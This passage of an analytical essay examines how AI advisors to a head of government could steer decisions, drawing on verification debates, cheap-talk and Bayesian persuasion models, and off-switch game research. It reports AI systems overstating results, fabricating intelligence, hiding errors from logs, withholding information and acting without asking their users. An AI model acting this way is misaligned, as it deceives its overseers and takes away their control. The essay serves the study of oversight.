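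The grid plan gives him some support. A head of government does not have 83 hours to go through the thousand assumptions, but ten engineers could share the work and finish in little more than a day. They would need to find only one serious flaw to send the plan back, and would not have to design a better grid.

Christiano was replying to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky had argued that people cannot inspect the output of a system more capable than they are and determine whether its consequences will be good. He reasoned that the output takes effect through the real world, which nobody fully understands, and that the system may have found options its checkers would never think of. On this view, people can check a pair of factors such as 83 × 97 by multiplying them, but they have no similar way to check whether a plan for a grid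 will serve the country well for forty years.

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, argued in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022) that the factoring example is a special case. The difficulty of checking a claim depends partly on what kind of claim it is. If the advisor claims that a power line can avoid a national park, it can show the route, and anyone with a map can check it. If it claims that no likely combination of failures would black out the capital, it can't show anything so simple, and a sceptic must search for such a combination. If the claim rests on a thousand assumptions, there are 166,167,000 possible groups of three to consider. Engineers have ways to narrow the search, but it could still take longer than drawing up a passable plan.

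Wentworth's everyday example is the single-hose portable air conditioner, which blows indoor air out through the hose and so draws warm air into the house from outside. Buyers feel cold air from the front and leave good reviews. Christiano disputed how serious the flaw is, but the example still shows that being able to check something is different from knowing what to check. The leader who heard about the port closure also didn't know what to check.

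The work of current AI systems provides some evidence of this. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reports that reviewers' ratings of AI work can be surprisingly poorly correlated with the progress the AI made. One reason is that runs in which the AI cheats and overstates its results accomplish less but look better. Reviewers are also much more likely to miss cheating unless someone tells them to look for it and what kind to look for. Many of the failures seem to involve AI reviewers that are too easily fooled, so human engineers might do better. The piece reports no clear and obviously intentional lies, at least from Anthropic's models, but it says that their work on very hard tasks is often extremely misleading. A reviewer who looked only for outright falsehoods would presumably miss much of that.

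Christiano is probably right about most of the thousand assumptions, and his critics are probably right about claims that concern the plan as a whole. This is enough to refute premise 4 when competent people have the access and time to examine the plan model. It does not affect premise 3. If the engineers get the same two pages as the leader, they cannot check the 0.3, however much time they have, because they do not know it is there.

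### Choosing the ends and leaving the means

The leader might also reply that she never needed to judge the plan, because her job is to decide what the country should aim for, and how to achieve it is a technical matter. A passenger who tells a taxi driver to go to the airport controls where she goes, even if she does not know the roads. If this reply is right, premise 1 is too strong, because the leader can control what matters without being able to tell a good transformer schedule from a bad one.

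Much of this is right. No leader has ever understood every means her government uses, and one who tried would neglect the choices only she can make. But the taxi passenger has advantages the leader lacks. She can describe her destination completely in two words, she will know within the hour whether she has arrived, and she can get out if the driver goes the wrong way.

The leader's aims are not so complete. Suppose she asks for a grid that is cheap and reliable, and the advisor must decide whether to bury the cables in the north. Burying them costs an extra 2 billion and prevents 40 million household-hours of power cuts over forty years, so it is worth doing only if a household values an hour of electricity at more than 50. The advisor cannot work out from "cheap and reliable" whether the value is above or below 50. Whoever supplies that number decides what the country is aiming for, even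 though it looks like a technical detail. The plan may contain dozens of numbers like this, including the cutoff that excluded villages of fewer than 500 people.

The leader could give the advisor her own figure for the value of an hour, and for some choices that would work well. But people often discover what they want by seeing what it would involve. A leader who puts cheap electricity first may change her mind when she learns that it means flooding an inhabited valley. If the advisor treats the flooding as a detail of implementation and doesn't mention it, she never gets the chance to reconsider her goal.

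The leader also needs to know whether the plan is achieving her ends. The passenger can see the airport, but the leader may wait ten winters for a fair test of the grid, and until then she depends on progress reports. If the advisor also writes those reports, premise 3 still applies, even though she has left only the means to the advisor.

The division between ends and means therefore works best where the leader can state her aim precisely, see the result soon and reverse a mistake. Buying copper at the lowest price is a good candidate. Many ordinary government decisions are close enough to this that she can delegate them and lose little. The decisions where it fails tend to be large and slow ones, such as the choice of grid. (An advisor that really did share all her ends would remove some of these difficulties, though not necessarily all of them.)

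### Persuasion or deference

In the comments under the LessWrong post, a reader who mostly thinks about somewhat weaker systems doubted that AI advisors would be so dangerous. Human technical advisors are often misaligned too, the commenter argued. For example, they exaggerate the threats their own field deals with, or have political biases. Politicians trust them too much or too little, but this has not been deadly to democracies. The commenter expected, with low confidence, that AI advisors would cause problems about as large, unless leaders could no longer understand the issues even with the help of opposing advisors and the simple default actions became catastrophic. The commenter also suspected that developers would control what their systems say on the biggest questions, and asked what catastrophe an AI could talk people into that a human advisor could not.

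The post's author suggested that many smaller decisions, such as distrusting a particular aide, might together be catastrophic, and had no single catastrophe in mind. The author's main answer was that the AI might not need to be very persuasive. It would gain trust by visibly succeeding in many areas, and it would summarise the documents and conversations the politician relied on to understand the world. The author thought human advisors have been safer because they found it hard to influence many decision-makers at once and because leaders still did most of the thinking about whether to believe them.

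After this exchange, the author and the commenter disagreed less than the post's title suggests. The commenter accepted that leaders would probably be strongly tempted to defer to systems as capable as the author had in mind. But the commenter preferred to call the problem a "temptation to defer on every strategy question due to AI competence", and thought it odd to call it persuasion when so little depended on persuasive skill. An earlier post, *Risks from AI persuasion*, had similarly left open whether persuasion is a separate threat or one example of the difficulty of aligning AI.

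Another commenter put much more weight on persuasion, comparing it to falling in love with someone you know is bad for you. If AI systems can bypass a leader's judgement like that, independent information may not save her, because she won't care enough to act on it. The four premises don't include this possibility.

The numbered argument fits the deference reading better. It requires only that the leader accept advice she cannot judge, so it applies even if the advisor's reports are dull and unpersuasive, or if the advisor is sincerely mistaken. On this reading, limiting emotional appeals or training officials to recognise AI-written text would do little for a leader who knows the advice comes from an AI and follows it because it has usually been right.

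A third commenter mentioned a British case that is closer to deference. Police banned Israeli fans from a football match, partly citing an earlier visit by the Israeli team to the United Kingdom that an AI system had made up. The local police chief resigned over the affair. Nothing suggests that the system was trying to get the fans banned. The police seem to have relied on its output without checking it, although football fixtures are public and easy to check. A leader whose advisor's reports rest on the only plan model would have no independent source to check them against.

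## How a supplier of information steers a decision

The British police acted on a false statement, but an advisor can also steer a leader into a bad decision using only true statements. Somebody has to choose what goes into the two pages on the grid, and each choice can produce distortion, whether or not anyone intends it. Distortion means any selection, omission, framing or falsehood that moves the leader away from what full information would support.

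### Steering with true statements

An advisor influences the choice of grid before it compares any costs, because it decides which options to compare. It might leave out the option of patching the old grid and waiting five years for transformers to get cheaper.

Listing that option might not be enough. In *Pandering to Persuade*, Che, Dessein and Kartik (2013) model an advisor that shares the decision-maker's aims, except that it ignores what she would gain by rejecting every project. To keep her from rejecting them all, it leans towards projects that will look good to her once it has recommended them, even when another project would be better for both. It might recommend the backbone because that case is easy to make, although the regional grids would serve the country better. Chung and Harbaugh similarly find that experts known to be unbiased tend to recommend what the decision-maker already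 favours, and that she discounts their advice.

Then the advisor selects evidence. Suppose 30% of transformer deliveries were late over the past ten years, but 60% were late over the past two. Both figures are correct, but they lead to opposite recommendations.

A summary can mislead even when every number in it is right. The backbone's expected cost is 43.6 billion, but its actual cost will be either 40 billion or 52 billion. A summary that gives only the average hides from the leader that she is making a bet. Even if she sees both outcomes, the framing might change her decision when she is tired, though it would not change a perfectly rational leader's. For example, the advisor can write that the backbone saves 2.4 billion on average compared with the regional grids, or that it is a gamble that will save or lose 6 billion.

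The advisor can also choose when to ask for the leader's approval. If it asks an hour before the factory's offer expires, she has little time for questions.

The measure of success affects how the leader will judge the plan for years. Suppose the advisor reports the average time without power per household in a country of 10 million households. If a town of 5,000 households loses power for four days in January, the national average rises by less than three minutes. The outage would hardly show up in the annual report, though the town's residents might think the grid had failed.

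A leader can miss dissent even when nobody censors it. Suppose 400 engineers comment on the draft plan and the advisor sorts their comments by importance. One engineer writes that the 0.3 is out of date, but the system files the comment under scheduling details, where the leader never sees it. Warnings can get lost this way even when no AI system sorts them. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, drawing on a Los Angeles Times report, describes the investigation of a missile strike on an Iranian school that killed an estimated 120 children. Investigators found that the military had missed a note in which an intelligence analyst had recorded the relevant fact, and that the military's systems did not exchange data.

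Finally, one estimate can come back to the leader looking like several. The treasury copies the 0.3 into its budget forecast, and the grid operator copies it into a construction schedule. The advisor then cites both as confirmation in its next report. The leader now has three documents that give the same risk of delay, all based on one reading of the shipping records. Counting them as independent estimates is the same mistake as counting six reports from one AI system as six witnesses, except that here nobody set out to deceive her.

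### The Chinese ship

The false intelligence report that Raskin and Garcia cited in their letter to Trump is a real example of several of these problems. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. The report circulated in the American military in the spring, during the war with Iran, and claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

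Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* gives a fuller version of CNN's account. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, and sent it out. Armed personnel prepared to board the ship, and military aircraft were already in the air. According to BOL News' *AI-generated false report puts Chinese ship in U.S. crosshairs*, officials discovered the error when they examined the underlying intelligence shortly before the operation, which they then called off.

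All of this comes from four anonymous sources. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial product, and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions. One source said that the report "almost started a war". That claim is hard to assess from outside, but boarding a Chinese ship by mistake would have been dangerous.

Nobody in the story was trying to deceive anyone. The standard format probably made the mistake much harder to notice, because commanders are used to trusting documents in that format. A chatbot's answer on a screen might have made them ask where it came from. In the formatted report, a guess about a manifest looked like a trained analyst's conclusion from the evidence.

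The officials could correct the mistake because the intelligence still existed separately from the chatbot's account and they opened it. They had control under the three-part test, but they learned the fact only just in time. If the chatbot had held the only copy of the manifest, asking it to confirm the cargo might well have produced the same answer.

We can't easily tell how reassuring the outcome is, because reporters are much more likely to hear about errors that somebody catches. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* reports that, according to CNN's sources, comparable errors had happened before and the military has no joint guidelines for catching them. Some older intelligence officials complained that AI puts analysts under pressure to produce reports faster, according to Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de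 o operațiune*, and several sources thought that young analysts question the tools too little.

The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that AI may give the leaders of nuclear-armed states false confidence in their information. It recommends that governments examine ordinary sensors and conventional platforms as well as the nuclear command system. The ship episode supports that advice, because the error began with a routine question about a cargo list.

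### How much cheap talk can convey

The officials could read the underlying intelligence, but a leader who has only the advisor's report must work out what to believe from the report and from what she knows about the advisor. Economists have studied how much a sceptical, perfectly rational person could learn in her position.

Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender loses nothing by sending it and the receiver cannot verify it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced the standard model. Suppose the country needs between 0 and 10 gigawatts of backup power, with every amount equally likely, and only the advisor knows how much. The leader's loss is the square of the gap between what she buys and what the country needs. The advisor's objective is the same, except that it scores best when she buys half a gigawatt more than the country needs, a bias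 of 1/20 of the range.

If the leader believed every number the advisor gave her, it would overstate the need by half a gigawatt. Knowing this, she would subtract half a gigawatt, so it would overstate by a full one, and so on. Exact numbers would soon be worthless, but vague statements can survive. In the most informative equilibrium (a pattern of behaviour that neither side can improve on by changing alone), the advisor sends one of three messages:

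- The need is below 1.33 gigawatts, and the leader buys 0.67.
- The need is between 1.33 and 4.67 gigawatts, and she buys 3.
- The need is above 4.67 gigawatts, and she buys 7.33.

She can believe these messages because exaggerating by a whole category would make her buy more than even the advisor wants. If the need is 4 gigawatts, for example, the advisor wants her to buy 4.5. She buys 3 if the advisor sends the honest message, which is 1.5 less than it wants, and 7.33 if it exaggerates, which is 2.83 more.

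Dean (2017), in the lecture slides *Cheap Talk*, derives how many different messages are possible with a given bias. If *b* is the bias as a fraction of the range, *n* messages are possible only when 2*bn*(*n* − 1) is less than 1. With *b* = 1/20, this gives 0.6 for three messages and 1.2 for four, so three is the maximum. Once the bias reaches 1/4, even two are impossible. An advisor with that bias would want 2.5 gigawatts when the country needed none, which is halfway between zero and the 5 gigawatts the leader would buy without advice. If the need were any higher, the advisor would prefer 5. It would therefore never gain by reporting a low need, and the leader would learn nothing from its reports.

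Even three vague messages reduce the leader's typical error (the square root of the average squared error) from 2.9 gigawatts to 1.3. But the advisor sends the same message whether the need is 5 or 9 gigawatts, so the leader buys the same amount in both cases. According to the economist Mezzetti, this insensitivity to the details is the general lesson of the cheap-talk literature. If the leader let the advisor choose, the error would be only 0.5 gigawatts, provided she was right about the size of its bias.

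Even this much communication is not guaranteed. Dean points out that there is always another equilibrium, in which the advisor picks its messages at random and the leader ignores them. The messages have meaning in the model only by convention, so the advisor could just as well use the names of football teams.

The model assumes that the leader knows the advisor's bias, which is the assumption that fits AI advisors worst. If the bias could be either 1/20 or 1/3, she cannot tell whether a report of high need carries any information. The model also assumes that the advisor knows the true need and reasons strategically about how she will read its reports. Current AI systems may not do either reliably, so their reports could be more informative than the model predicts, or wrong.

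Another assumption is that the advisor faces no penalty for lying. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2009) studies a model in which it does. Developers train AI systems to be honest, and this training might act like such a penalty if it made large falsehoods less likely than small exaggerations. The leader would have to find out how strong this effect is in a particular system.

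The limit also applies to advice about a single quantity, as Chakraborty and Harbaugh (2006) note, but the grid plan involves many. An advisor that wants more of everything can't credibly say how much backup power the country needs. It may be able to say credibly that the north needs more than the south, because exaggerating one region's need means understating the other's. So a leader who distrusts the totals could still learn something by asking the advisor to rank the regions by need.

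### Facts the leader can verify

The leader can learn much more if the advisor has documents she can check. In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom studied advisors that can withhold information but not lie about it. They found that a sceptical reader can often learn everything such an advisor knows.

Suppose an independent shipping institute has estimated the probability that the transformers will arrive late. The estimate is 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, each equally likely. The advisor has the institute's report and can either show it to the leader or withhold it. The advisor's objective favours the backbone, so it does better when her estimate of the risk is lower.

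If she sees no report, she might start by assuming the average, 0.4. But an advisor with an estimate of 0.1 or 0.3 would have shown it to her, so the missing estimate must be 0.5 or 0.7, which average 0.6. An advisor with an estimate of 0.5 would then also do better to show it, so the missing estimate must be 0.7, and she should refuse the backbone. Economists call this process unravelling. She learns the truth by assuming the worst about anything missing, even though the advisor would rather have hidden it.

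In 1985 the accounting theorist Ronald Dye showed that this reasoning can fail when the leader does not know whether the advisor has anything to disclose. Suppose she thinks there is only a 50% chance that the institute wrote a report. An advisor with an estimate of 0.1 or 0.3 still shows it, but an advisor with 0.5 or 0.7 stays quiet, because the leader cannot distinguish it from an advisor that has no report. When she sees nothing, her estimate should be (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.125 × 0.5 + 0.125 × 0.7) / 0.75, or about 0.47.

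The backbone is the better choice whenever the probability of delay is below one half, so she approves it. One time in eight, however, the advisor has an estimate of 0.7, which makes the backbone's expected cost 48.4 billion, against 46 billion for the regional grids. She reasons correctly in every case, but in these cases the advisor has hidden the estimate that should have changed her mind. She could solve the problem by phoning the institute, but only if she knew that it existed.

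An AI advisor is closer to Dye's case than to Grossman's and Milgrom's, because it is hard to know what the advisor knows. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) give several reasons in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*. An AI agent works from material that its supervisor may not have seen. The supervisor also can't easily tell what the agent has learned by reading its internal parameters, and the agent typically constructs its explanations after the fact. Officials could fix part of this by logging every document the advisor opens. They could then see that the institute's report had reached the advisor, but not whether the report affected the 0.3.

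It is also easier for an advisor to feign ignorance than to feign knowledge. Tian (2026), in *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments*, describes a model by Bergemann, Koh and Morris in which a more capable AI agent can imitate a less capable one, but the less capable one cannot necessarily do the reverse. Similarly, the advisor can pretend that it never found the institute's report, but it can't produce a genuine report that the institute did not write. (It could forge one, so the leader must be able to check with the institute for the argument to work at all.)

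Unravelling also requires the leader to know which facts the advisor would want to hide. If she doesn't know whether its objective favours the backbone or the regional grids, a missing report could be bad news for either. *Mandatory disclosure of conflicts of interest* (2022) studies advisors that can withhold information but not lie, and whose bias the decision-maker doesn't know. It examines whether and when forcing them to reveal that bias would make her better off.

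### Choosing what to test

An advisor that must by law disclose everything it finds can still influence the decision by choosing what to look for. *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition* (Pei, 2015) extends Crawford and Sobel's model to an advisor that must acquire its information at a cost before it reports. Such an advisor can study a question less instead of withholding the answer. For example, the grid advisor can avoid having to disclose awkward facts about last year's deliveries by never asking about them.

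*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows how much such choices can influence a decision. In its example, a prosecutor must report the full result of his investigation to a judge but decides which witnesses and forensic tests to use. To apply the same numbers to the grid, suppose the plan is sound with probability 0.3, and the leader approves it if she thinks the probability is at least 0.5. Without further information, she would refuse every such plan. The advisor's objective is approval, whether or not the plan is sound.

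A stress test that always gave the right answer would win approval 30% of the time. The advisor gets more approvals with a test that passes every sound plan and passes each unsound plan with probability 3/7. Out of 100 plans, all 30 sound ones pass, and so do 30 of the 70 unsound ones. A plan that passes is therefore sound with probability 0.5, which is just enough for approval. The leader approves 60 of the 100 plans, although she knows that only 30 are sound and that the advisor designed the test to maximize approvals.

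The test does not make her right more often. If she refused all 100 plans, she would be right about the 70 unsound ones. With the test, she is right about the 30 sound plans she approves and the 40 unsound ones she refuses, which is also 70. The advisor gets the whole benefit of the test, even though it supplied accurate information and reported every result honestly.

This works because the advisor loses nothing when a test fails, since the leader would have refused the plan anyway. The advisor can therefore accept 40 certain refusals in exchange for 60 approvals that only just reach her threshold. If she had initially given the plan a 0.6 probability of being sound, she would have approved it without a test, and the advisor would have had no reason to run one. So a good record may reduce both the information the leader receives and how hard she checks.

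She can improve her position by requiring a higher probability that a plan is sound before she approves it. In this example, the approval rate is 0.3 divided by her threshold. If she could credibly insist on a probability of 0.9, the advisor's best test would win approval for only a third of the plans, and only about three of the 70 unsound ones would pass. But she would then have to refuse some plans she thought were probably sound, which is hard to do when the old grid is failing.

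Any advisor's power to persuade her is also limited. If she approves only plans that are at least 50% likely to be sound given what she has seen, and 30% of plans are sound, she cannot approve more than 60% of them. Kamenica and Gentzkow show more generally that an advisor can't gain more from any other form of communication, including cheap talk and selective disclosure, so even a skilled liar would do no better against this leader than an honest advisor with a carefully chosen test.

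That protection depends on the strong assumptions that the leader knows exactly what the test was and that the advisor reports the result truthfully. Kamenica and Gentzkow argue that these assumptions are sometimes realistic. Major medical journals consider a clinical trial only if the researchers registered it before enrolling any patients. Tobacco companies commissioned outside studies of smoking. They could limit the precision of these studies but might have found the results hard to suppress.

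An AI advisor could meet these assumptions better than most human staffs. Officials could write down the stress test in advance, keep a copy of the system and run the test again. But the leader in the grid example has a two-page report that the plan passed. If she believes that only one unsound plan in ten would pass, she will put the probability that the plan is sound at 0.81. If the test in fact passes every plan, she will approve all 100, including the 70 unsound ones. The theory is about people who understand how the information was produced (Kamenica 2019).

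Doubts about the advisor's honesty may have little effect until they become large. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* considers reports that follow the official procedure with some probability and otherwise contain whatever the sender likes. Suppose the leader thinks there is a 10% chance that the advisor will report a pass whatever the test finds. The advisor can compensate by making the official test stricter, and still get approval 60% of the time. But if she puts that chance above 3/7, or about 43%, a pass can't raise her confidence to 0.5 however strict the test is, so she refuses everything.

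The leader and the advisor must also start from the same belief, here that 30% of such plans are sound. In *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*, Alonso and Câmara study what happens when the two start from different beliefs. If an AI advisor wrote most of what the leader has read about electricity grids, it may have supplied the 30% as well, and the ceiling of 60% would then protect her only if the 30% was right.

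The advisor in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model cares only about approval, while a real system's preferences might be much closer to the leader's. That closer match would not reliably help her, because Kamenica and Gentzkow find that it can lead the advisor to communicate less.

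## Why an advisor that shares the leader's aims may still withhold

An advisor whose only objective is approval can mislead a leader with a carefully chosen test. The obvious remedy is an aligned advisor, one whose aims match hers, which would withhold information only when she was better off without it. According to a well-known argument, such an advisor would leave important decisions to her anyway. This argument works best when the leader knows at least as much as the advisor, and in the grid example she knows much less.

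### The off-switch game

The argument comes from *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). In the paper's model, an assistant can take an action for a person immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while she decides whether to allow it or switch the assistant off. The action is worth *U* to her, and switching off is worth zero. The assistant's only objective is to benefit her, but it doesn't know *U* because it isn't sure what she wants.

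Suppose the cheapest grid plan floods an inhabited valley. The plan is worth 5 billion to the leader if she can accept the flooding and −10 billion if she can't, and the advisor thinks there is an 80% chance that she can. Going ahead without asking is worth 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 10 = 2 billion on average. If asking does no harm in itself, it is worth 0.8 × 5 = 4 billion on average, because she will refuse in exactly the cases where the plan would harm her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that an assistant never loses by waiting for a rational person to decide, and that it strictly gains if it thinks the action could be either good or bad for that person.

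Asking the leader is useful only if her refusal is evidence that the plan is bad. A lightning strike could also stop the plan, but it would be as likely to stop a good plan as a bad one, so the advisor has no reason to expose itself to lightning. The more often the leader decides wrongly, the weaker the evidence from her refusal. If she gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, asking is worth 4 − 6*e* billion, which beats going ahead only if she errs less than a third of the time. If the advisor were 98% sure that she would accept the flooding, it would ask only if her error rate was below about 4%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. They say it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch, because the car is nearly certain what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge.

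An aligned advisor therefore has less reason to ask the leader what she wants as it gets to know her, but it may still have reason to ask her for information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that an assistant that knew a person's aims exactly could still do something that person knew would be disastrous, because it lacked a fact the person had, as the grid advisor lacked the news about the port.

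*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) finds that the assistant's choice depends on just five statistics, whatever the assistant believes and whatever pattern human error takes. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes two cases in which the assistant may not defer. If it can learn what the person wants from another source, it may prefer to disable the switch, learn, and then decide for itself. If it starts with wrong beliefs about the person's values or rationality, it may resist correction even though its designers built it to defer. This second objection goes back to Carey.

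### When the assistant knows more

In the original game, the person knows everything relevant that the assistant knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In their main example, a person wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of its operating system, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The assistant has some code for the job. The code is equally likely to be legacy code, which works only on version 1.0, or modern code, which works only on version 2.0, and only the assistant knows which. Both of them receive the same payoff if the code runs, and zero if it doesn't:

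| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks before running the code, she learns nothing from its request about which kind of code it has. She should refuse on version 1.0, where running the code would be worth −1 on average, and agree on version 2.0, where it would be worth +2. The average payoff over all four cases is 1.

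They can do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. When asked, she still refuses if she has version 1.0 and agrees if she has version 2.0, but the average payoff rises to 7/4. Garber and colleagues show that no other arrangement does as well. The whole improvement comes from the case where she has version 1.0 and the code is legacy. That code suits her machine, but she would have refused it if asked, so the assistant gains her 3 by running it without asking.

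So an assistant can share a person's aims exactly, serve a perfectly rational person, and still have reason to bypass her. If she sees everything the assistant sees, that reason disappears, because the assistant loses nothing by always deferring. But giving her only some of the missing information can lead the assistant to ask her less often, because what she learns makes new divisions of labour possible, and the best of them may involve less asking. Garber and colleagues describe a variant with three operating system versions, 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0. If the person can see only the first digit, the best assistant asks every time. If she can see the whole version number, the best assistant runs one of its two kinds of code without asking. Her average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3, but she makes the decision half as often.

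Communication has a similar effect. If the assistant can report everything it has observed, it can always leave the decision to the person. In the file example, she would then run the code only when it worked, for an average payoff of 2, which is better than either arrangement without reports. But when the assistant can report only a little, letting it report slightly more can make it defer less. Garber and colleagues construct games in which an assistant that always asks the person hardly ever does so once it can send one additional message. Two pages leave little room to report on a plan with a thousand assumptions, so a third page would not necessarily lead the advisor to consult the leader more.

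These are small, constructed games with one round, a rational person and no penalty for asking her. Garber and colleagues leave open how often similar cases arise in practice. The grid advisor also can't sign contracts on its own. The closest it can come to running the code is to settle an assumption itself and leave it out of the two pages.

An aligned system may also keep quiet because speaking up would not change the leader's decision. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) gives the example of a chief executive with no technical background who supervises an AI coding agent. The agent proposes to rewrite the company's login system. The rewrite is worth 430 to her if it is sound and −840 if it has a hidden bug. She puts the chance of a bug at 30%, so she expects the rewrite to be worth 49. The agent has read the code and knows there is a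 bug, but it can only go ahead or ask for a review, which costs 100. If it asks, she will approve the rewrite because she expects a gain, and the loss will be 940 instead of 840. The agent shares her aims completely, so it goes ahead without asking.

Tong's remedy is a convention that the agent asks only when it knows of a problem. The leader then stops the rewrite whenever the agent asks, and the average payoff rises from 49 to 271. The example is somewhat artificial, because a real agent could describe the bug or decline to proceed. But the leader might not understand the description, or might receive so many warnings that she approves by default. Tong also shows that the failure can fade over repeated rounds, as the leader learns from results and from the agent's requests.

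### Hiding things for the leader's benefit

An aligned assistant may also actively reduce what a person can see. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) defines an interfering action as one that gives the person less information than another available action with the same immediate reward and the same effect on the world. Free information never makes the best decision worse for a person deciding alone, so it is surprising that an assistant acting for her would ever interfere. Emmons and colleagues find three reasons why it might.

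One reason for an advisor to withhold some information is to pass on other information. Suppose a user asks an assistant for a list of the available versions of CUDA, software for running programs on graphics chips. The assistant knows which versions won't work with her other software, but in this example it can't send her a message. Its best policy is to delete those versions from the list, so that whichever one she picks will work. She learns more from the shortened list than from the full one if she knows that the assistant does this. Otherwise, she gets a false picture of what is available.

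An assistant may also distort what a user sees to learn what she wants. Suppose she is choosing between two computers with ordinary processors, and the assistant will later have to choose for her between an ordinary computer and one with graphics chips. If it doesn't know which she prefers, it can make one of the first two look as if it had graphics chips and see which she picks. Similarly, the grid advisor could falsely tell the leader that she must choose between flooding the valley and paying 3 billion more, to learn how much she cares about the valley.

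The last reason to withhold information is that people make mistakes. In another example, a user must choose between two settings for a command. The worse setting is worth 0, and the better one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. The manual tells her which setting is better and by how much, while a summary tells her only which is better. Emmons and colleagues use a standard model of human error, in which people choose wrongly more often when they think less is at stake. With the manual, she chooses wrongly 27% of the time when the difference is 1 and almost never when it is 7, so her average payoff is 3.86. With the summary, she treats the difference as 4, chooses wrongly about 2% of the time, and gets 3.93 on average. The gain from knowing less is tiny and depends on the model of error, but people who prepare briefings for busy leaders often reason this way.

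If the assistant and the person can communicate freely, the first two reasons for withholding disappear, because each can tell the other what it knows or wants. Emmons and colleagues doubt that communication would remove these reasons in practice, since messages take time to read and the two may misunderstand each other.

In a simulation, a person chooses one of five products with the help of an assistant. She can see one feature of each product, and the assistant can see another feature of some of them and can hide products from her. When the assistant knew nothing that she didn't, hiding any product made her worse off. As it learned more, it was worth hiding more products, until losing her own information outweighed the benefit. When she chose almost at random, the best policy was to hide four of the five. Similarly, an advisor that shares a leader's aims but knows far more than she does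 might well show her only one plan when she is tired.

### Training on what people can see

The theorists assume that these assistants share the person's aims, but developers have to produce that alignment. One common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare results and training makes the system more likely to produce the kind they prefer. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows that when those people see only part of each result, training favours whatever looks best to them, which may not be what is best.

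Lang and colleagues define two ways in which the resulting system can fail. Deceptive inflation means that people overestimate its results by more than they would overestimate those of the best possible system, and that its results look better to them as a consequence. Overjustification means that people underestimate its results by less, but that the results themselves are worse, because the system gave up something valuable to make a good impression. They prove that if training settles on a system that is not truly the best, and the truly best one would not have scored highest, then the trained system must show at least one of these failures. (The proof assumes that the same result always looks the same to the people judging it.)

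Suppose a plan worth 6 has a flaw that the advisor reports, and reviewers rate it at 6. A plan worth 4 whose flaw stays hidden might get 8. Training would favour the hidden flaw and lead reviewers to overestimate the plan by 4, which is called inflation. Suppose instead that a sound plan worth 6 is rated at 4 because reviewers cannot see how carefully the advisor prepared it. The advisor could spend time and money worth 1 on a long appendix that proves its care, which would raise the rating to 5 but reduce the plan's worth to 5. This is called overjustification, and Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends an hour-long meeting with her supervisor detailing last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

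How people interpret silence can affect which failure appears. In one example, a system installs software and can stop error messages from reaching the log. If reviewers tend to trust a log that contains no errors, the system learns to hide its errors. In another example, the standard log contains only errors, so a successful installation leaves no message. If reviewers suspect that silence means the system skipped the job, the system learns to produce a long log that they would rather not read. A leader who becomes more suspicious of short reports may therefore get longer ones without getting better plans.

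Developers can do better if they know what the reviewers could see and what the reviewers would infer from it. Training that used this knowledge found the best behaviour in three of four small tests, while ordinary training found it in none. Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three successes to luck, because the feedback fit more than one account of what the reviewers wanted. In such cases, no amount of further feedback of the same kind would show which account is right. The method also requires a model of each reviewer's beliefs, which can differ from person to person.

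Their analysis leaves out systems that report their own results to the people who judge them, though they mention that an AI system managing someone's money could assure her that the money is growing when it isn't. A grid advisor that writes its own progress reports would be in the same position, so its training could go wrong in more ways than these examples show.

### Better outcomes and less control

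The person in the file example is better off with the assistant that sometimes goes ahead without her, but she has less control because half the time she doesn't get to decide. Nayebi (2025) proves in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* that whether a system accepts correction is logically independent of whether it leaves its user better off on average, so neither guarantees the other.

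Someone who thinks alignment solves the problem could reply that the assistant in the file example is not fully aligned, because the payoffs should include any value the person places on deciding for herself. If being asked were worth more than 1.5 to her each time, always asking would be the best policy, and an assistant that shared all her aims would follow it. Garber and colleagues make the related point that the payoffs in their game may not capture everything the person cares about.

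This is a good reply to the example, but it does not go far enough for a leader. She probably wants control more as insurance against a misaligned advisor than for its own sake. An advisor that assumed it was aligned would give that insurance no value, and would consult her less often than she should want. The insurance matters even if the advisor is aligned today, because the company that owns it might change it next year.

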